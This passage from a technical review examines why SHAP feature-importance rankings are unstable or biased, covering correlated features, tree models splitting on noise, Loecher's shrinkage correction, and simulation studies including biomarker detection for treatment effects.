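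Suppose the outcome is $x_1$ plus random noise of standard deviation 1, and $x_2$ is a proxy whose correlation with $x_1$ is 0.99. A least-squares fit to 100 rows gives the proxy the larger coefficient in about 24% of samples. That share falls to about 8% with 400 rows and to less than 0.1% with 2,000. The ranking of the two features is therefore unreliable in small samples but becomes reliable with more data.

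If two features are interchangeable, more data can't determine which should rank higher. But a uniquely defined regression function must treat them the same way, so both are signal or both are noise. Unavoidable randomness in the ranking therefore affects only the order of two features of the same kind. It makes a statement such as "income matters more than debt" unreliable, but it doesn't prevent an analyst from separating signal from noise. If a signal feature and a proxy swap ranks, the cause is limited data or a poor learning method, and the theorem does not rule out fixing either.

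Instability is nevertheless common in practice. Caraker and colleagues found it in 68% of 77 public datasets. How unstable the importance is depends on the learning method. The lasso tends to keep one feature from a correlated group and give the others zero importance, so the ratio between them can be infinite. A random forest trains its trees independently, so the importance of interchangeable features evens out as the number of trees grows. In boosted trees, an early choice of one feature affects all the later trees. For boosted trees, Caraker and colleagues' idealized theory predicts that at a correlation of 0.9, the favoured feature will have 5.3 times as many splits as the others, but in their simulations the factor was between 1.3 and 2.5, depending on tree depth.

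#### What remains possible

Caraker and colleagues list three cases where the theorem's assumption doesn't hold: uncorrelated features, a deterministic procedure that produces only one model, and an algorithm with a built-in bias toward some features. The last two make the ranking reproducible but don't make it correct. A deterministic procedure can still rank the features differently on a new sample.

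Otherwise, an analyst has to give up one of the three properties. A ranking from a single model is faithful and complete but can change with retraining. Caraker and colleagues prefer to give up completeness. Their method, DASH, trains many models with different random seeds and averages each feature's mean absolute SHAP value. Interchangeable features have the same expected average, so the method reports them as tied. In a finite set of models the averages will still differ slightly, so the researchers treat a pair as unresolved if the average difference is less than 1.96 standard errors.

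For features with a real difference in average importance, they give a formula for the number of models:

$$M_{\min} = \frac{2.71\,\sigma^2}{\Delta^2},$$

where $\Delta$ is the average difference in importance and $\sigma$ is its standard deviation between models. If the difference is as large as the standard deviation, three models are enough. If it is a fifth as large, the formula requires 68. As the difference approaches zero, the number grows without limit, so reporting a tie is the only practical option for features that are nearly interchangeable.

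A feature ranking can be stable across seeds and still be wrong about signal and noise. Models trained on the same rows with different seeds are all affected by the same chance patterns in those rows. If the proxy happens to predict the outcome better than the signal feature in that sample, averaging over more seeds will only make the wrong order more consistent. Training each model on a bootstrap sample, drawn at random from the same rows, would show some of this uncertainty, but only new data can correct the error.

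## Why do tree models give noise features non-zero SHAP values?

A chance pattern in the training rows can make a proxy rank above a signal feature or give a pure noise feature a non-zero SHAP value. Tree models are especially prone to splitting on noise because of how they choose splits, and they favour noise features with many distinct values. SHAP values then accurately reflect the effect of those splits.

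### How a noise feature gets into a tree

A decision tree repeatedly splits the training rows in two. At each step, the usual algorithm tries every threshold on every candidate feature and keeps the split that most reduces the training error. A continuous feature with 120 different values has 119 possible splits, compared with one for a feature with two values, so it has many more chances to fit the outcome by luck.

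The effect appears even in a branch with only four remaining rows, two with outcome 1 and two with outcome 0. Suppose one noise feature has two values and divides the rows two and two. With probability 1/3 it separates the outcomes perfectly. Otherwise it leaves one of each outcome on both sides, which doesn't reduce the error. Another noise feature has four distinct values, so the tree can divide the rows one and three, two and two, or three and one. This feature always reduces the error, because the tree can at least split off a single row. If the two features are independent, the one with four values reduces the error more than the other in six cases out of nine, equally in one, and less in two.

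A tree may also have to split on noise because it can split on a two-valued feature only once per path. After that split, each branch contains only one of the feature's values. If this is the only signal feature, every later split on that path must use a noise feature.

Random forests, which average many trees, can also use noise features because each split considers only a few features, drawn at random to make the trees differ. If five of 50 features are signal and each split draws three candidates, all three are noise about 72% of the time, and the tree must then split on noise or stop.

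Once a tree has split on a noise feature, the fitted model uses that feature, so the null-player axiom no longer applies. In an example from the SHAP software documentation, a tree splits only once, and the feature it splits on gets the whole difference between the prediction and the average prediction. The same calculation applies when the split is due to chance. If a tree's only split is on a noise feature and divides the rows into two equal groups with average outcomes of 0.6 and 0.4, the feature's SHAP value is $+0.1$ or $-0.1$ in every row.

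### One binary signal among five features

Most of the simulation evidence on this bias comes from Markus Loecher. *From unbiased MDI Feature Importance to Explainable AI for Trees* (Loecher, 2020) reuses a design that Strobl and colleagues used in 2007 to study older importance scores. The simulated data have 120 rows and five independent features. $X_1$ is continuous, and $X_2$ to $X_5$ have 2, 4, 10 and 20 categories. In the null case, the outcome $Y$ is independent of all five features. In the power case, $Y$ depends only on $X_2$, and the probability that $Y = 1$ is 0.35 in one category and 0.65 in the other. *Debiasing SHAP scores in random forests* (Loecher, 2023) repeats the design with 100 forests of 400 trees each and varies the strength of the signal. All the SHAP values in the 2023 paper are marginal.

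For the true regression function in the power case, mean absolute SHAP is 0.15 for $X_2$ and zero for the other features. A simple comparison of two proportions would usually detect this signal, because the two categories differ by 0.30 in the probability of the outcome and, with 120 rows, the observed difference has a standard error of about 0.09.

Loecher compared SHAP with Gini importance, also called mean decrease in impurity, which adds up the reduction in training error from all of a feature's splits. In the null case, both scores favoured the continuous feature and the ones with many categories, although a fair score would treat all five features alike. In the power case, Gini importance failed, giving $X_2$ the lowest average score of the five. SHAP did better but still inflated the noise features' scores, and Loecher describes its separation of signal from noise as moderate.

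SHAP has an advantage over Gini importance here because its contributions can be positive or negative. A noise feature may raise a prediction in one tree and lower it in another, and these contributions partly cancel when the forest averages its trees. Gini importance adds up only positive numbers, which can't cancel.

The non-zero scores don't break any of the Shapley axioms, because the trees do split on the noise features. Loecher says the scores violate missingness, but that property only concerns absent features.

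Baudeu, Wright and Loecher asked the same question in a 2022 workshop paper, *Are SHAP values biased towards high-entropy features?* Entropy measures how unpredictable a feature's value is, and is 1 bit for a fair coin and about 4.3 bits for 20 equally common categories. Entropy describes the problem slightly better than the number of categories, since a feature with 20 categories offers few useful splits if nearly every row falls in one of them. Loecher concludes in the 2023 paper that SHAP is strongly biased toward high-entropy features, which distorts the ranking in the power case.

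The bias doesn't always change the ranking. *Integrating Random Forests and Generalized Linear Models for Improved Accuracy and Interpretability* (2023) reports a very similar test with a binary signal feature, a normally distributed noise feature and three noise features with 4, 10 and 20 categories. In the classification version, the probability of the outcome is 1/3 or 2/3, so the signal is about as strong as in Loecher's power case. Over 50 repetitions with 50 to 1,000 rows, TreeSHAP identified the signal feature, and only Gini importance failed to do so.

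TreeSHAP failed in another test from the same paper, with 250 rows and 100 features. Fifty of the features were correlated with each other, including all six signal features, and the other 50 were independent noise. When the signal explained only 10% of the outcome's variance and the correlation was high, TreeSHAP ranked the independent noise features above the signal features on average. The correlated features carry similar information, so the trees divide splits among them, while each independent noise feature has chance patterns that no other feature shares.

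### Fifty features with different numbers of values

Loecher's other simulation has 50 independent discrete features, and feature $j$ takes the $j+1$ values $0, 1, \dots, j$. A random set $S$ of five features from the first ten determines the outcome:

$$P(Y = 1 \mid X) = \text{Logistic}\Bigl(\tfrac25 \sum_{j \in S} \tfrac{X_j}{j} - 1\Bigr).$$

The effects are weak, since moving a signal feature from its lowest to its highest value changes the probability by at most ten percentage points. Each forest has 100 trees. Each split considers three random features, and a leaf can contain a single row. Loecher repeated the process 100 times.

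The measure of success is the AUC (area under the curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen signal feature has a higher score than a randomly chosen noise feature. Random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Some scores use each tree's out-of-bag rows, which are the roughly one third of rows left out of the bootstrap sample the tree trains on. The rows in the sample are its in-bag rows.

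| Score | Average AUC |
|---|---|
| Gini importance, corrected with out-of-bag rows | 0.92 |
| Shrunken SHAP | 0.89 |
| SHAP, out-of-bag rows only | 0.73 |
| SHAP, all rows | 0.66 |
| Permutation importance | 0.65 |
| SHAP, in-bag rows only | 0.56 |
| Gini importance | 0.10 |

Permutation importance is the loss of accuracy from shuffling a feature's column. The corrected Gini and in-bag figures appear only in the 2020 paper, and the shrunken SHAP figure only in the 2023 paper. The other four figures are identical in both, although the 2020 paper gives the sample size as 1,000 rows and the 2023 paper as 2,000. One of these is presumably a mistake.

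An AUC of 0.66 is poor for this problem. The effects are additive and each goes in one direction, so an analyst could rank the features by the size of their correlation with the outcome. By a normal approximation, that ranking would have an AUC of about 0.97 with 2,000 rows and 0.88 with 1,000. The data therefore contain enough information to find most of the signal features, but much of it is lost in fitting the forest and computing its SHAP values.

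The design also links relevance to the number of values, because the signal features all come from the ten features with the fewest values. Ranking the features from fewest values to most, without using the outcome, would give an AUC of 0.94, higher than that of any score in the table. The reverse ranking would give 0.06, close to the 0.10 of Gini importance. The simulation is therefore good at exposing a preference for features with many values, but a high AUC could also come from a correction that goes too far and favours features with few values.

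### In-sample and out-of-sample SHAP values

Analysts usually compute SHAP values by applying the whole forest to its own training rows. For each row, this mixes in-bag trees, which trained on the row, with out-of-bag trees, which did not. A deep tree partly memorizes its training rows. If a leaf contains one row, the tree's prediction there is that row's own outcome, and SHAP divides the credit among the features whose splits isolated the row. In-bag trees all push the row's prediction toward the same outcome, so the contributions of noise features add up across trees. In out-of-bag trees, splits on noise features push the prediction in either direction, so their contributions partly cancel. This explains why the AUC is lowest when the SHAP values come from in-bag trees, highest when they come from out-of-bag trees, and in between when they come from both.

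Using out-of-bag rows doesn't solve the problem, however, because the noise splits are still in the trees and still move the prediction for a new row. Mean absolute SHAP measures the size of these movements without comparing them to the outcome. Loecher therefore tried multiplying each SHAP value by the outcome, 0 or 1, before averaging. A noise feature's positive and negative contributions then cancel on new rows, where they are unrelated to the outcome, but not on training rows, because the splits were fitted to those outcomes.

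*LLpowershap* (2024) uses the outcome more directly, with Shapley values that divide the model's prediction error for each row among the features. Noise features had lower values on test rows than on training rows. Because tree models sometimes use noise features, which makes zero a poor cut-off, the method also adds five columns of random numbers to the data and uses the highest score among them as a benchmark.

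Loecher argues for computing SHAP values on new rows, on the principle that a model should not be validated on the data used to fit it. *OTCliM* (2024), a study of optical turbulence in the atmosphere, instead computes them on the training data because predictions are usually closer to the true values there. That is a weak reason if the aim is to separate signal from noise, since part of the closeness comes from memorization.

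In-sample values can also be too low. *Forecasting in the Fog* (2026) compares in-sample and out-of-sample values for a random forest that predicts inflation. With the data available at the time of each forecast, the importance of the unemployment rate was 0.025 in-sample and 0.107 out-of-sample. For current consumer price inflation, the values were much closer, at 0.761 and 0.834.

### How shrinkage works

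Loecher proposes a correction that keeps SHAP values but reduces those that don't carry over to new data:

1. Split the data into parts A and B, and train a separate forest on each.
2. For every row in B, compute SHAP values from forest B, which trained on that row (in-sample), and from forest A, which did not (out-of-sample).
3. For each feature, regress the out-of-sample values on the in-sample values and record the slope, $\beta_j$.
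4. Multiply the feature's in-sample values by $\beta_j$.

The feature's shrunken importance is the mean absolute value of the results. A single-forest version compares the in-bag and out-of-bag values of its trees.

A simple model shows why the slope separates signal from noise. Let $s$ be a feature's SHAP value in the true regression function, and let $e$ and $e'$ be the errors that forests B and A add to it. The in-sample value is $s + e$ and the out-of-sample value is $s + e'$. If the errors are unrelated to each other and to $s$, the slope is

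$$\beta_j = \frac{\operatorname{Cov}(s + e,\; s + e')}{\operatorname{Var}(s + e)} = \frac{\operatorname{Var}(s)}{\operatorname{Var}(s) + \operatorname{Var}(e)}.$$

For a noise feature, $s$ is always zero, so the slope is zero. The two forests learned different chance patterns from different rows, so one forest's pattern doesn't help predict the other's. If a signal feature's true SHAP values have a standard deviation of 0.15 and its errors have a standard deviation of 0.05, the slope is $0.0225/0.025 = 0.9$, so the feature loses only a tenth of its importance.

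In a version of the first simulation with 240 rows and probabilities of 0.25 and 0.75, the in-sample SHAP values of $X_2$ explained 91% of the variance of its out-of-sample SHAP values. The share was 5% or less for each of the four noise features. Shrinkage moved the noise features' SHAP values toward zero and hardly changed those of $X_2$.

The slope is close to zero only if many separate chance effects average out, as they do for a feature with many values. Suppose a noise feature has two values and no interactions. By chance, the feature raises forest B's prediction by 0.02 and lowers forest A's by 0.03. The in-sample and out-of-sample values then lie on a straight line with a slope of $-1.5$. Multiplying by the slope replaces forest B's error with forest A's, which is larger. Loecher's designs hardly test this case because most of their noise features have many values.

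#### Passenger numbers on the Titanic

Loecher also applied the method to the Titanic passenger list, using a forest that predicts survival from age, sex, ticket class and passenger ID. The ID is just a number in the list. Its SHAP values varied widely, so its global importance was large. In the explanation for passenger 42, the ID had the second-largest effect on the predicted chance of survival, while ticket class was a distant fourth.

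No one knows the true regression function for the Titanic data, but Loecher has a good argument that passenger ID is noise. Randomly shuffling the IDs, which destroys any link with survival, barely changed the spread of their SHAP values. The ID gets credit because it differs for every passenger and so offers as many splits as possible. Using only out-of-bag rows reduced its importance but did not remove it. After shrinkage, its contribution for passenger 42 was tiny.

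### Optimal trees, CART, XGBoost and SHAP

Noise features also get non-zero SHAP values in boosted trees, where each tree is built to correct the errors of the earlier ones. In *Comparing interpretability and explainability for feature selection*, Dunn, Mingardi and Zhuo (2021) generated data from a known tree with six features. $X_1$ to $X_5$ are uniform between 0 and 1, but a quarter of the values of $X_4$ are missing and $X_5$ is rounded to one decimal place. $X_6$ is 0 or 1 with equal probability. The average outcome is 1 or 2 when $X_6 = 0$, depending on $X_4$, and 3 or 4 when $X_6 = 1$, depending on $X_5$. $X_1$, $X_2$ and $X_3$ are noise, although each has more distinct values than any of the other three features.

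Dunn and colleagues compared XGBoost, a popular program for boosted trees, with two kinds of single tree. CART, the standard algorithm, chooses one split at a time, while Optimal Trees chooses all the splits together. They computed SHAP values only for the XGBoost model. They repeated the experiment 2,000 times with random noise of standard deviation 1 and 2 in the outcome, and scaled each set of scores to add up to one. The table gives the averages for 5,000 rows. Its first column of numbers uses the equal-sharing rule to give the share of mean absolute SHAP that each feature would get if the model were exactly right.

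| Feature | SHAP, true function | SHAP, noise 1 | SHAP, noise 2 | XGBoost's own score, noise 1 | XGBoost's own score, noise 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $X_1$ | 0 | 0.066 | 0.107 | 0.008 | 0.027 |
| $X_2$ | 0 | 0.066 | 0.106 | 0.010 | 0.034 |
| $X_3$ | 0 | 0.065 | 0.106 | 0.011 | 0.036 |
| $X_4$ | 0.15 | 0.141 | 0.145 | 0.019 | 0.044 |
| $X_5$ | 0.16 | 0.136 | 0.115 | 0.034 | 0.052 |
| $X_6$ | 0.68 | 0.526 | 0.421 | 0.919 | 0.807 |

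The three noise features together received 20% of the SHAP importance at the lower noise level and 32% at the higher one. On average, SHAP ranked every signal feature above every noise feature, but at the higher noise level $X_5$ scored only slightly above $X_1$. In both kinds of single tree, no noise feature had a score above 0.0004. The SHAP scores changed little as the sample grew from 100 to 5,000 rows.

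Dunn and colleagues conclude that SHAP underestimates $X_6$ because they take its correct share to be 0.8. That share is appropriate for scores that add up reductions in squared error, such as CART's. Mean absolute SHAP would give $X_6$ only 0.68 even with a perfect model, so much of the shortfall comes from how the score is defined. The definition also helps explain why SHAP gives noise features a larger share than XGBoost's own score does, since squaring makes small effects count for less relative to large ones. If one feature moves predictions by 1 and another by 0.1, the ratio of their effects is 10 to 1 in absolute size but 100 to 1 when squared.

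The comparison also doesn't show whether SHAP or XGBoost is at fault. Dunn and colleagues pruned the single trees, which removes splits that reduce the error too little, but for XGBoost they tuned only the maximum depth. They report that tuning other settings made no difference. If they had computed SHAP values for a pruned tree that never splits on $X_1$, that feature would have scored exactly zero. The data also came from a single tree, which favours models of that form. Dunn co-developed Optimal Trees, and all three researchers worked at the company Interpretable AI.

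In their other experiments, Dunn and colleagues generated random trees with up to 15 splits that used three of seven features. The outcome followed the tree without noise. With 5,000 rows, XGBoost was 99.8% accurate and its built-in importance scores for the four unused features were almost zero, but their SHAP importance was still noticeable. When they rounded four of the features to 2, 4, 10 and 20 values, CART became slower to find the right features, but SHAP performed about as before. They conclude that the number of values a feature takes doesn't bias SHAP. This seems to conflict with Loecher's result, but the settings are very different. Loecher's outcomes are mostly random and the forest trees grow as deep as they can, so far more of their splits fit chance patterns.

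### A rerun in 2026

*Interval-valued SHAP in Tree-Based Models* (Zhu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) reran both of Loecher's designs while testing its own correction. The method calculates how much each SHAP value could change if a few extra rows with unknown outcomes landed in the tree's leaves. A leaf with 3 positive outcomes in 4 rows predicts 0.75. With two extra rows, the prediction could range from 0.50 (3/6) to 0.83 (5/6). For a leaf with 30 positive outcomes in 40 rows, the range is only 0.71 to 0.76. Chance splits tend to create small leaves, so features that depend on those splits get wide intervals. The method scores each feature by the smallest absolute SHAP value in its interval.

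In the five-feature design, this reduced the importance of the noise features with many values. In the 50-feature design, with 2,000 rows, the results were quite different from Loecher's:

| Score | AUC, Loecher | AUC, Zhu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 0.66 | 0.82 |
| SHAP, out-of-bag rows | 0.73 | 0.85 |
| Shrunken SHAP | 0.89 | 0.79 |
| Smallest value in the interval | – | 0.83 |

Ordinary SHAP did much better in the Zhu simulation than in Loecher's, and shrinkage made it slightly worse. Zhu and colleagues ran only five repetitions, so differences of a few hundredths mean little, but a gain as large as Loecher's should still have been visible. Leaf size may explain the different results. The general protocol of Zhu and colleagues requires at least 5, 10 or 20 rows per leaf, while Loecher's leaves could contain a single row. They also compute SHAP values on test rows, which removes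 some of the in-sample inflation. If these differences explain the results, shrinkage mainly corrects errors that larger leaves and new rows would prevent.

The preference for out-of-bag rows has now held up in both studies, but the large benefit of shrinkage has not.

### Bias or accurate description?

Loecher acknowledges that the inflated scores are a bias only if the analyst wants to learn about the outcome. They describe the model correctly, because the trees do split more often on features with many values and place them closer to the top. The forest's prediction for passenger 42 depends on the passenger ID, so an explanation of that prediction should include the ID.

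Shrinkage is therefore a poor tool for explaining or auditing a model. Loecher proposes rescaling the shrunken values so that they add up to the prediction again, but this moves credit to other features. Suppose sex contributes 0.30 to a prediction and the ID contributes 0.20, with slopes of 1 and 0. Shrinkage leaves 0.30 and 0, and rescaling turns these into 0.50 and 0, which attributes the ID's effect to sex. The shrunken values also break the symmetry axiom, because two features that play identical roles in the model get different values if their slopes differ.

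For questions about the outcome, an analyst can instead change how the model is trained. Loecher points to older algorithms that choose the feature first and then its best threshold, so a feature with many thresholds has no advantage. "Honest" trees use one part of the data to choose the splits and another to estimate the prediction in each leaf. Splitting the data this way removes the split-selection bias but makes the predictions less accurate, because each step has fewer rows.

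An honest tree can still split on a noise feature, and the feature's SHAP value will then not be exactly zero. If each of the two leaves has 100 new rows and the outcome is a fair coin flip, the two leaf averages will typically differ by about 0.07. The search for the best split no longer inflates this difference, but the difference shrinks only in proportion to one over the square root of the number of rows in each leaf.

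## Does the ranking hold up when there are many noise features?

With many noise features, it is more likely that at least one gets a large score by chance. The previous section showed a similar effect for individual features that offer a tree many possible splits. The effect across features occurs even in a linear model, which has no splits.

### The largest of many chance scores

Suppose an analyst fits a least-squares regression to 400 rows. The features are standard normal and orthogonal, meaning uncorrelated with one another in the sample, and the random error in the outcome has variance 1. Each estimated coefficient then has a standard error of $1/\sqrt{400} = 0.05$. In such a model, a feature's mean absolute SHAP is the size of its coefficient times the average size of a standard normal variable, which is about 0.80. For a noise feature, the estimated coefficient is pure error, with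 an average size of $0.80 \times 0.05 = 0.04$. Its expected score is therefore

$$0.80 \times 0.80 \times 0.05 \approx 0.03.$$

A signal feature with a true coefficient of 0.1 has a score of $0.80 \times 0.1 = 0.08$, well above a typical noise feature. But the top of the ranking depends on the largest noise score. Among 100 independent standard normal errors, the largest in absolute size averages 2.75, so the highest-scoring of 100 noise features reaches about

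$$0.80 \times 2.75 \times 0.05 \approx 0.11.$$

In general, the expected largest score is $0.80\,c_m\,\sigma/\sqrt{n}$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the outcome error and $c_m$ is the average size of the largest of $m$ standard normal errors.

| Noise features | $c_m$ | 400 rows | 1,600 rows | 6,400 rows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.032 | 0.016 | 0.008 |
| 10 | 1.88 | 0.075 | 0.038 | 0.019 |
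| 100 | 2.75 | 0.110 | 0.055 | 0.027 |
| 1,000 | 3.44 | – | 0.069 | 0.034 |

One cell is empty because 1,000 columns cannot all be uncorrelated in 400 rows. Going from 100 to 1,000 noise features raises the largest noise score by only a quarter, while quadrupling the number of rows halves it. For a feature with a coefficient of 0.1 to match the largest noise score on average, the analyst needs about 350 rows with 10 noise features, 750 with 100 and 1,200 with 1,000. A coefficient half as large would require four times as many rows.

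The signal feature's estimate also varies from sample to sample. With 400 rows, the signal feature outranks any particular noise feature in about 86% of samples, but it outranks all 100 of them in only 24%. With 1,600 rows, it outranks all 100 in 88% of samples. The 86% figure is the AUC used in the previous section, and it doesn't depend on the number of noise features. With an AUC of 0.86, about 14 noise features rank above the signal feature on average if there are 100 of them, and about 145 if there are 1,000, so the top ten features can all be noise even when the AUC is fairly high.

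Computing SHAP values for more rows doesn't help, because the error is in the fitted coefficient. A lasso doesn't improve the ranking either. With orthogonal features, it moves every coefficient toward zero by the same amount, stopping at zero, so it never reverses the order of two features. It can remove noise features, but a penalty that removes every coefficient smaller than 0.16 removes all 100 noise features in about 87% of samples and the signal feature in about 88%.

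Even when the ranking is perfect, noise features can receive most of the credit. If the model also has five signal features with coefficients of 0.5, each scores 0.40, so they will almost always take the first five places. Together they score 2.0, while the 100 noise features score about 3.2, or 61% of the combined total. *AGOP-IxG* (2026) uses this kind of share, called noise feature mass, to compare explanation methods. Its gradient-based method had the lowest noise mass on every dataset in the benchmark, but still 0.244 on one of them. The benchmark leaves out misclassified rows because credit to noise features there may correctly describe how the model went wrong. That is sensible for judging explanations, but it excludes the rows where noise features probably do the most harm.

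### Ten signals among 1,000 features

The RoSHAP simulation by Xiang and colleagues has 990 noise features and only 600 rows. The outcome is one of two equally common classes. Each of the ten signal features is zero 30% of the time and otherwise normal, with standard deviation 3 and a mean that is positive in one class and negative in the other. The size of the mean falls in equal steps from 1.5 for $x_1$ to 0.4 for $x_{10}$. The noise features are zero 20% of the time and otherwise standard normal in both classes.

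Most of these signals are easy to detect individually. With 300 rows per class, the difference between the class averages should be about 9.9 standard errors for $x_1$, more than 4 for each of the first eight features and 2.7 for $x_{10}$. The largest difference among the 990 noise features should be about 3.4 standard errors. Ranking the features by this difference should therefore put about eight of the ten signals near the top.

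A single XGBoost model with SHAP did much worse. To reduce the role of chance, Xiang and colleagues draw a bootstrap sample, fit the model, add up the absolute SHAP values of each feature over the rows left out of the sample, and repeat. They then combine the totals from all the runs into one robust score:

$$\text{RoSHAP}_j = (1 - P_{0j})\,\frac{m_j^2}{s_j}.$$

Here $P_{0j}$ is the share of runs in which feature $j$ has a total of zero, $m_j$ is the median of its non-zero totals, and $s_j$ is the standard deviation of all its totals. The score multiplies how often the feature is active by its typical non-zero total ($m_j$) and by the size of that total relative to its variation ($m_j/s_j$).

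For example, suppose one feature is active in every run, and its total has a median of 10 and a standard deviation of 2. Its score is $100/2 = 50$. A second feature has a total of 10 in half the runs and zero in the rest, so its standard deviation is 5 and its score is $0.5 \times 100/5 = 10$. A plain average would score the second feature half as high as the first, but RoSHAP scores it only a fifth as high. RoSHAP therefore penalizes both noise features that a model uses by chance in a few runs and weak signals that the model often misses.

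| Method | Signals in the top 10 | Signals in the top 12 | Rank of the last signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP, single run | 4 | 5 | 670 |
| RoSHAP, 10 bootstrap runs | 8 | 8 | 317 |
| RoSHAP, 1,000 bootstrap runs | 7 | 8 | 85 |
| LIME | 6 | 6 | 999 |

Xiang and colleagues write that the single SHAP run found four signals in the top 12, but their published ranks show five, because $x_5$ is twelfth. Ten bootstrap runs ranked the top features about as well as 1,000 did, with a hundredth of the computation. The extra runs mainly helped the weakest signals, and even then dozens of noise features ranked above the last two of them.

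The single run looks unrepresentative, though. It gave $x_1$, the strongest signal, a score of zero, yet $x_1$ never had a total of zero in the 1,000 bootstrap runs, and LIME ranked it second. Either this was a very unusual fit or the single run differed from the others in some way. The results also come from one simulated dataset, so a typical analyst would probably gain less from bootstrapping than the table suggests. Some gain is plausible, because averaging over refits reduces the error specific to a single fit. Like averaging over random seeds, however, it can't remove chance patterns in the 600 rows.

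Xiang and colleagues also prove that a feature's total is approximately normal, which would let an analyst describe its uncertainty from a few runs. The proof assumes that the feature's SHAP values in different rows are independent. But all the rows in a run share one fitted model, and if the trees don't use a feature, its SHAP value is zero in every row. The ninth signal, $x_9$, had a total of zero in 37% of the 1,000 runs. If the rows were independent, this would imply that $x_9$ has a non-zero value in only about one row per run on average, but a feature that the trees use typically has non-zero values in many rows. The strong signals do have roughly normal totals in the simulation, but the theorem describes the weak signals poorly, and the analyst needs it most for those.

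The same instability appears in real data with many features. On a leukaemia dataset with 72 patients and 7,129 gene-expression measurements, Xiang and colleagues trained a model on each of three splits of the data. All three models classified the test patients perfectly, but their top three genes differed.

### Adding noise to a neural network

Claborne, Flores and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency of Feature Attribution in Deep Learning Architectures for Multi-Omics*, added noise features to real data and measured how the ranking of the original features changed. The data covered 138 metabolites (small molecules) and 4,896 proteins, measured in 60 samples of human lung cells, half of them infected with influenza. Their neural network has one branch for metabolites, one for proteins, and a final part that combines the two. They added between 100 and 4,000 random columns to the metabolite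 data and trained ten networks at each noise level.

They compared each ranking with the one from the original data using a version of Kendall's tau that gives more weight to the top places. It is 1 for identical rankings and $-1$ for opposite ones. Agreement stayed fairly high but fell steadily as they added noise. With a fixed network, accuracy on test data stayed nearly perfect even as the ranking moved further from the original, so accurate predictions did not mean the ranking was intact.

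Claborne and colleagues then tried to correct the drift by changing the layer sizes. As the number of noise features grew, they enlarged the metabolite branch and shrank the protein branch. The result depended on how large the protein branch was at the start:

| Starting size of protein layers | Layer sizes fixed | Layer sizes adjusted to the noise |
|---|---|---|
| 128 units | Ranking drifted, accuracy nearly perfect | Ranking more stable, accuracy fell |
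| 512 units | Ranking drifted less | Ranking less stable than with fixed layers |

Adjusting the layers therefore either lowered accuracy or made the ranking worse. Claborne and colleagues speculate that a large network uses noise features to reduce its training error, and that a smaller one is less able to do so. The experiments don't test this directly.

Much of the harm from the added noise was that the real metabolites fell relative to the proteins. In a joint ranking, the top metabolites fell further as the number of noise columns grew. When Claborne and colleagues ranked the metabolites only against each other, the noise did not seem to change how much their ranks varied between runs. Those ranks already varied a lot, and some features that usually ranked near the top fell below the median when the model was trained from a different random start.

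This experiment uses the original SHAP ranking as its reference, not a known correct ranking. A lower tau shows that noise changes the ranking, but the original ranking may have been wrong. With 60 samples and thousands of often correlated measurements, many different sets of features may separate infected from healthy cells equally well.

A second dataset shows why we can't use predictive accuracy to decide which ranking is right. Claborne and colleagues trained networks to tell several virus strains apart and got average AUCs of 0.71 and 0.76, depending on how the networks combined their branches. They then trained random forests on only the top 10% of features by SHAP and got AUCs of 0.75 and 0.71. The selected features were useful for prediction even though the rankings were unstable.

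### Which patients benefit from a treatment?

Svensson, Hermansson and colleagues (2025), in *Overview and practical recommendations on using Shapley Values for identifying predictive biomarkers*, provide more detailed success rates. A biomarker is a patient characteristic such as a blood measurement. It is prognostic if it predicts how a patient will do under any treatment, and predictive if it changes the effect of the treatment. The function of interest is the average treatment effect among patients with characteristics $x$,

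$$\tau(x) = E[Y^{(1)} - Y^{(0)} \mid X = x],$$

where $Y^{(1)}$ and $Y^{(0)}$ are the patient's outcomes with and without the treatment. A purely prognostic biomarker is a signal feature for the outcome but a noise feature for $\tau$.

Their main simulation has 19 biomarkers. Only $x_3$ and $x_4$ change the treatment effect, both non-linearly. Seven others are prognostic and have much stronger effects on the outcome, and the remaining ten have no effect. In the trial version, three quarters of patients are randomly assigned to the treatment. In the observational version, only a quarter get the treatment, and patients with a poor prognosis are more likely to get it.

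No patient's treatment effect is directly observable, so the researchers estimated $\tau$ with six methods. The T-learner fits separate outcome models to treated and untreated patients and subtracts their predictions. The S-learner fits one model with treatment as an extra input. The X-learner uses each group's model to fill in the other group's missing outcomes. The R-learner and DR-learner first adjust the data for expected outcomes and the probability of treatment, then model the effect directly. A causal forest splits the data to find differences in the treatment effect. The researchers then fitted boosted trees to each set of estimates and ranked the biomarkers by mean absolute SHAP.

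The table gives the percentage of 100 simulations in which $x_3$ or $x_4$ ranked first. Random guessing would put one of them first about 10% of the time.

| Method | Trial, 500 patients | Trial, 1,000 | Observational, 500 | Observational, 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T-learner | 0 | 27 | 0 | 6 |
| S-learner | 70 | 98 | 22 | 63 |
| X-learner | 11 | 73 | 34 | 82 |
| R-learner | 48 | 91 | 38 | 89 |
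| DR-learner | 49 | 91 | 32 | 82 |
| Causal forest | 18 | 28 | 12 | 15 |

With 1,000 trial patients, the success rate ranged from 27% to 98% across the six methods, although all used the same data and the same SHAP step. The difference comes from how accurately each method estimates the treatment effect. Svensson and colleagues confirm this by comparing estimated and true effects in 10,000 new patients. The more accurate the estimates were, the further the best predictive biomarker scored above the best non-predictive one.

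The T-learner fails because it estimates the treatment effect by subtracting the predictions of two models, one for each group. In the true treatment effect, $x_3$ and $x_4$ have mean absolute SHAP values of about 0.42 and 0.30. The prognostic biomarker $x_5$ raises the outcome by 2 per unit in both groups, so its effect should cancel. But if the two models estimate its slope as 2.3 and 1.7, the difference of 0.6 gives $x_5$ a mean absolute SHAP value of 0.48, the highest of the three. Small errors in estimating a strong prognostic effect can therefore outweigh a real but weaker treatment effect. With 500 patients, separate linear regressions would typically put the two slopes within about 0.1 of each other, so much of the error comes from the boosted trees inside the T-learner, not from the limits of the data.

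When Svensson and colleagues removed the prognostic effects, the T-learner did at least as well as the other methods, but it got worse fastest as they made those effects stronger. At some settings, the T-learner and the causal forest did worse than random guessing because they systematically ranked prognostic biomarkers too high.

The success rates, including the S-learner's 98%, apply only to finding one of the two predictive biomarkers, so they don't show how often both ranked above all the noise features. Some biomarker also always ranks first, even if none is predictive. Svensson and colleagues illustrate this with synthetic data based on a schizophrenia trial, where an earlier analysis found it unlikely that the treatment effect varied much between patients. Three methods ranked a symptom score first, and the other three chose years since diagnosis.

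### Strong signals and better-fitting models

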